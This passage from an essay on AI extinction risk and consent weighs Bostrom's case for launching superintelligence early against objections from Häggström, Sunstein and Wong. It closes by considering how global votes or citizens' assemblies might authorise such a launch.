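Infinite wealth adds surprisingly little in the lower two rows, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Longer lives add much more, because a person who already has plenty of money can still benefit from another hundred years. People can also weigh a chance of dying from AI directly against a lower chance of dying from cancer.

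Scott Aaronson's 2 percent limit is therefore acceptable on the growth figures in the first two rows but slightly too high in the third. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is too high in both of the more cautious rows unless AI also extends lives.

Jones works out what a planner should do to maximise total welfare, which is closer to the cost-benefit rule. But everybody in his models is alike, so the planner's choice is also best for each person, and we can read it as what they would all agree to. Real people differ, and Jones points out that the poor have more to gain from extra consumption and should be more willing to gamble than the rich. A farmer in Malawi and a dentist in Zurich could both be well informed and reasonable and still disagree about the same AI.

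In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong finds a similar problem with proposals to alter the climate. He argues that hypothetical consent gets its authority from the conditions under which we imagine people choosing, and that everyone has to be able to accept those conditions. This is hard when a project would change what a good life is like. He adds that if the values built into the exercise determine the answer, we could appeal to those values directly and leave consent out. This seems right about AI. Asking a hypothetical reasonable person may be unnecessary if every plausible version of that person would say yes, and if the versions disagree, picking one means deciding for everybody else.

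### Surgery on eight billion patients

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped make extinction by AI a serious subject, made the best-known case for accepting a large risk of it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless someone finds a way to stop ageing.

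His simplest calculation takes the average person to have 40 years left. If a superintelligence worked as intended, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone then increases a person's expected lifespan if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

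which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. Even if AI added only 20 years of life, the same sum would justify a risk of up to a third.

People can also wait for AI to become safer, so Bostrom asks how long they should wait. In his model, each person has a one-in-40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. Suppose the risk from launching today is 10 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Launching now gives a person a 90 percent chance of the long life. Waiting a year lowers that chance to 88.7 percent (0.975 × 0.91), so they should not wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent, waiting a year raises their chance from 50 percent to 53.6 percent, and the best wait under his formula is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent.

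In more elaborate versions, the best choice is usually to wait months or a few years. He thinks the most useful time to pause is after a superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth," in his words), because researchers could then test the actual system.

Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Even so, the one-in-40 death rate affects the result. Among eight billion people, that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, while 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about one person in 130. The higher rate makes sense as an average over a lifetime, but a decision about next year should use next year's rate. At that rate, with a starting risk of 10 percent, waiting a year gives a 90.3 percent chance of the long life, slightly better than the 90 percent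 from launching at once.

The calculation also counts 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom recognises that many people would disagree, since few would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately. He allows for this only mildly. Someone who thinks the long life would be twice as good as the one they have should accept at most a 50 percent chance of death, and someone who thinks it would be a tenth better should accept at most 9 percent.

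In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström angrily complains that there is "not a word about consent" in the paper. He suspects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd. He calls it paternalism to tell people that they are confused about what they want and then gamble with their lives based on a calculation.

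The comparison with surgery supports him. A surgeon may be right that a patient would live longer with a bypass, but she can't operate if the patient refuses. Bostrom himself cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people making decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their lives, but it is also a good reason to ask them what they want.

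### The people who die waiting

Bostrom's argument leads to the strongest objection to the consent test. A woman with a fatal cancer never agreed to a pause in AI development. If superintelligence could have cured her, the people who voted for the pause chose a course on which she dies, and they didn't ask her. If healthy people may veto the launch and she may veto the delay, these individual vetoes leave no permissible option, as in the case of the child who freezes because her country may not burn coal.

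One reply is that disease kills the woman, whereas the AI company would kill its victims. People generally have a stronger duty not to kill than to rescue, and someone who needs a new drug has no right to have it made in a way that might blow up the town. But a government that imposes a pause does more than fail to help, because it stops other people from trying. If a man deliberately blocks a lifeguard's path and a swimmer drowns, the man shares the blame even though the sea killed the swimmer.

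But if the lifeguard was about to drive a jeep through a crowd of sunbathers, blocking him was right. Stopping a rescue is much easier to justify when the rescue would endanger people who haven't agreed to it. So the distinction between causing death and failing to prevent it still matters here, though less than it does on the beach, because most of the people AI endangers also stand to benefit from it. Many would prefer to wait and some would not. Bostrom explains that the old and the sick have little time left, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so they have more reason to want an early launch than young, healthy and comfortable people do. An AI company has no better claim than anyone else to settle this disagreement for everyone.

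Another reply is that a delay is reversible, unlike extinction. If people wait a year and decide it was a mistake, they can still launch. But the delay is irreversible for the 62 million people who die during that year, so this reply works only if the wait achieves something. Each percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths. Even if a successful AI would have saved everyone who died during the year, the delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. That is hard to do if safety research is making no progress.

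A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom worries that each time a launch date arrived, the people in charge would decide "not today", especially if they were neither old nor ill. He adds that work might continue in secret or move to the armed forces, and that computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are good objections to a careless ban, but they are weaker against a pause with a fixed end date, inspections and a vote on whether to renew it.

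The woman with cancer might also get some of what she needs without superintelligence. AI built for particular medical tasks could help find treatments while superintelligence is delayed, and Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine developed this way would make a much longer delay worthwhile.

### When caution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the same difficulty in environmental law two decades earlier. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a possible danger before scientists have proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle, which hold only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. He criticizes the strong version, which requires regulators to restrict anything that might be harmful, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

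He thinks this version is useless because it forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Years of testing protect patients from bad drugs but also delay good ones for patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout, and it is unclear whether this prevented more harm than it caused through anxiety, depression and suicide.

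Sunstein suggests that people miss this partly because they dislike losses much more than they like equal gains. They see a death caused by a new technology as a loss, but a death the technology would have prevented as part of the normal course of things. Anyone who dismisses the woman with cancer may be making this mistake. Sunstein's criticism defeats the individual veto for the same reason it defeats strong precaution. It has less force against collective consent, because voters can choose one risk over another.

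In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to see how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And for some dangers, nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.

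All three seem to apply to AI. But Sunstein's own objection still partly applies to the narrower rule. Bostrom would say that superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague, so delay has a worst case too. Someone still has to judge which catastrophe is more credible.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle, which they consider part of international law, and from the human right to life. But the woman with cancer also has a right to life, so a duty to regulate doesn't settle how long a pause should last or who should decide.

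### Asking the whole world

Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, is the closest existing case of a project that would need the whole world's consent. If a country sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, nobody could opt out. Refusing would also leave people exposed to danger from the warming.

Under one set of guidelines, the Oxford Principles, researchers should "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people affected. Wong doubts that anyone could do this for the whole planet. He also rejects inferring consent from similar risks that people already accept, because experts would then decide which risks count as similar and the public would have little say.

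He argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on their ideal of democracy. Those who think citizens should take part in decisions directly will want explicit consent, while those who are content with elected representatives may settle for approval by a legitimate institution. He doesn't choose between them. His argument is a good reason not to assume that only a referendum could make AI legitimate. But either kind of democrat needs an institution that represents the people exposed to the risk and has the power to say no, and no such institution exists for AI.

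The United Nations is the obvious candidate, but every country has one vote in its General Assembly, so countries with only a few percent of the world's people can form a majority. Counting by population would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, and China's government doesn't answer to voters. A fairer rule might require approval from a majority of countries that together contain most of the world's people, with governments holding referendums where they can, but dissidents would still have little say.

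It is just as difficult to decide how large a majority should be enough. Häggström asks for "a solid majority of the world's population". If two-thirds were enough, up to 2.7 billion people could face a risk they had voted against. Raising the threshold towards unanimity would reduce that number but make the rule more like the individual veto.

Bostrom could object that requiring more than half the vote favours waiting, and that people die while they wait. The best answer is again that people can reverse a delay, because after a "no" they can vote again in two years with better evidence. That justifies requiring more than a bare majority to launch, provided the next vote takes place.

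Voters would also need to understand the question. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for decisions about personal data, including whether companies may use it to train AI. Organisers would choose members at random, but make sure the group resembled the wider population. The members would hear from the different sides, discuss the question, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Ireland has used assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider abortion and same-sex marriage.

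A world assembly of 1,000 people would have about 180 members from India and 42 from the United States. It could reject the companies' proposal and ask for a safer one, which a yes-or-no ballot can't do. It might approve research on a system but require another vote before its release, close to the point where Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful. That second vote would come too late if building the system was itself the dangerous step, so the assembly would first have to decide whether it was.

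Whoever picks an assembly's expert witnesses can influence the result, and AI companies own much of the relevant evidence. The eight billion people outside the assembly would not have agreed to anything, just as interviewing 1,000 people for a poll does not get everyone else's consent. Ireland dealt with this by putting both questions to a referendum afterwards. An assembly on AI could likewise draft the question and explain the evidence before a wider vote.

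Kyi and colleagues also discuss a principle that people should be able to withdraw their consent later. If someone withdraws consent to the collection of their personal data, a company can at least stop collecting it. People might not be able to withdraw consent to a superintelligence after it is launched, which is another reason to grant consent in small steps.

About three in ten of the world's people are under 18. Leaving them out would bias the vote, because by Bostrom's reasoning the young have the least to lose by waiting. Countries could let teenagers vote and give parents an extra vote for each younger child. Parents would presumably use some of those votes in their own interest, but they already make most of the other decisions that affect whether their children live or die.

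Future people can't vote, and Wong notes that a rule requiring their explicit consent would be impossible to satisfy. A guardian could speak for them, perhaps with the power to delay a decision and demand more evidence, but shouldn't be able to block a project for ever, since future people might also want the cures. The guardian would matter most for outcomes short of extinction, such as a damaged climate or a world in which machines make the important decisions, because future people would have to live with the result.
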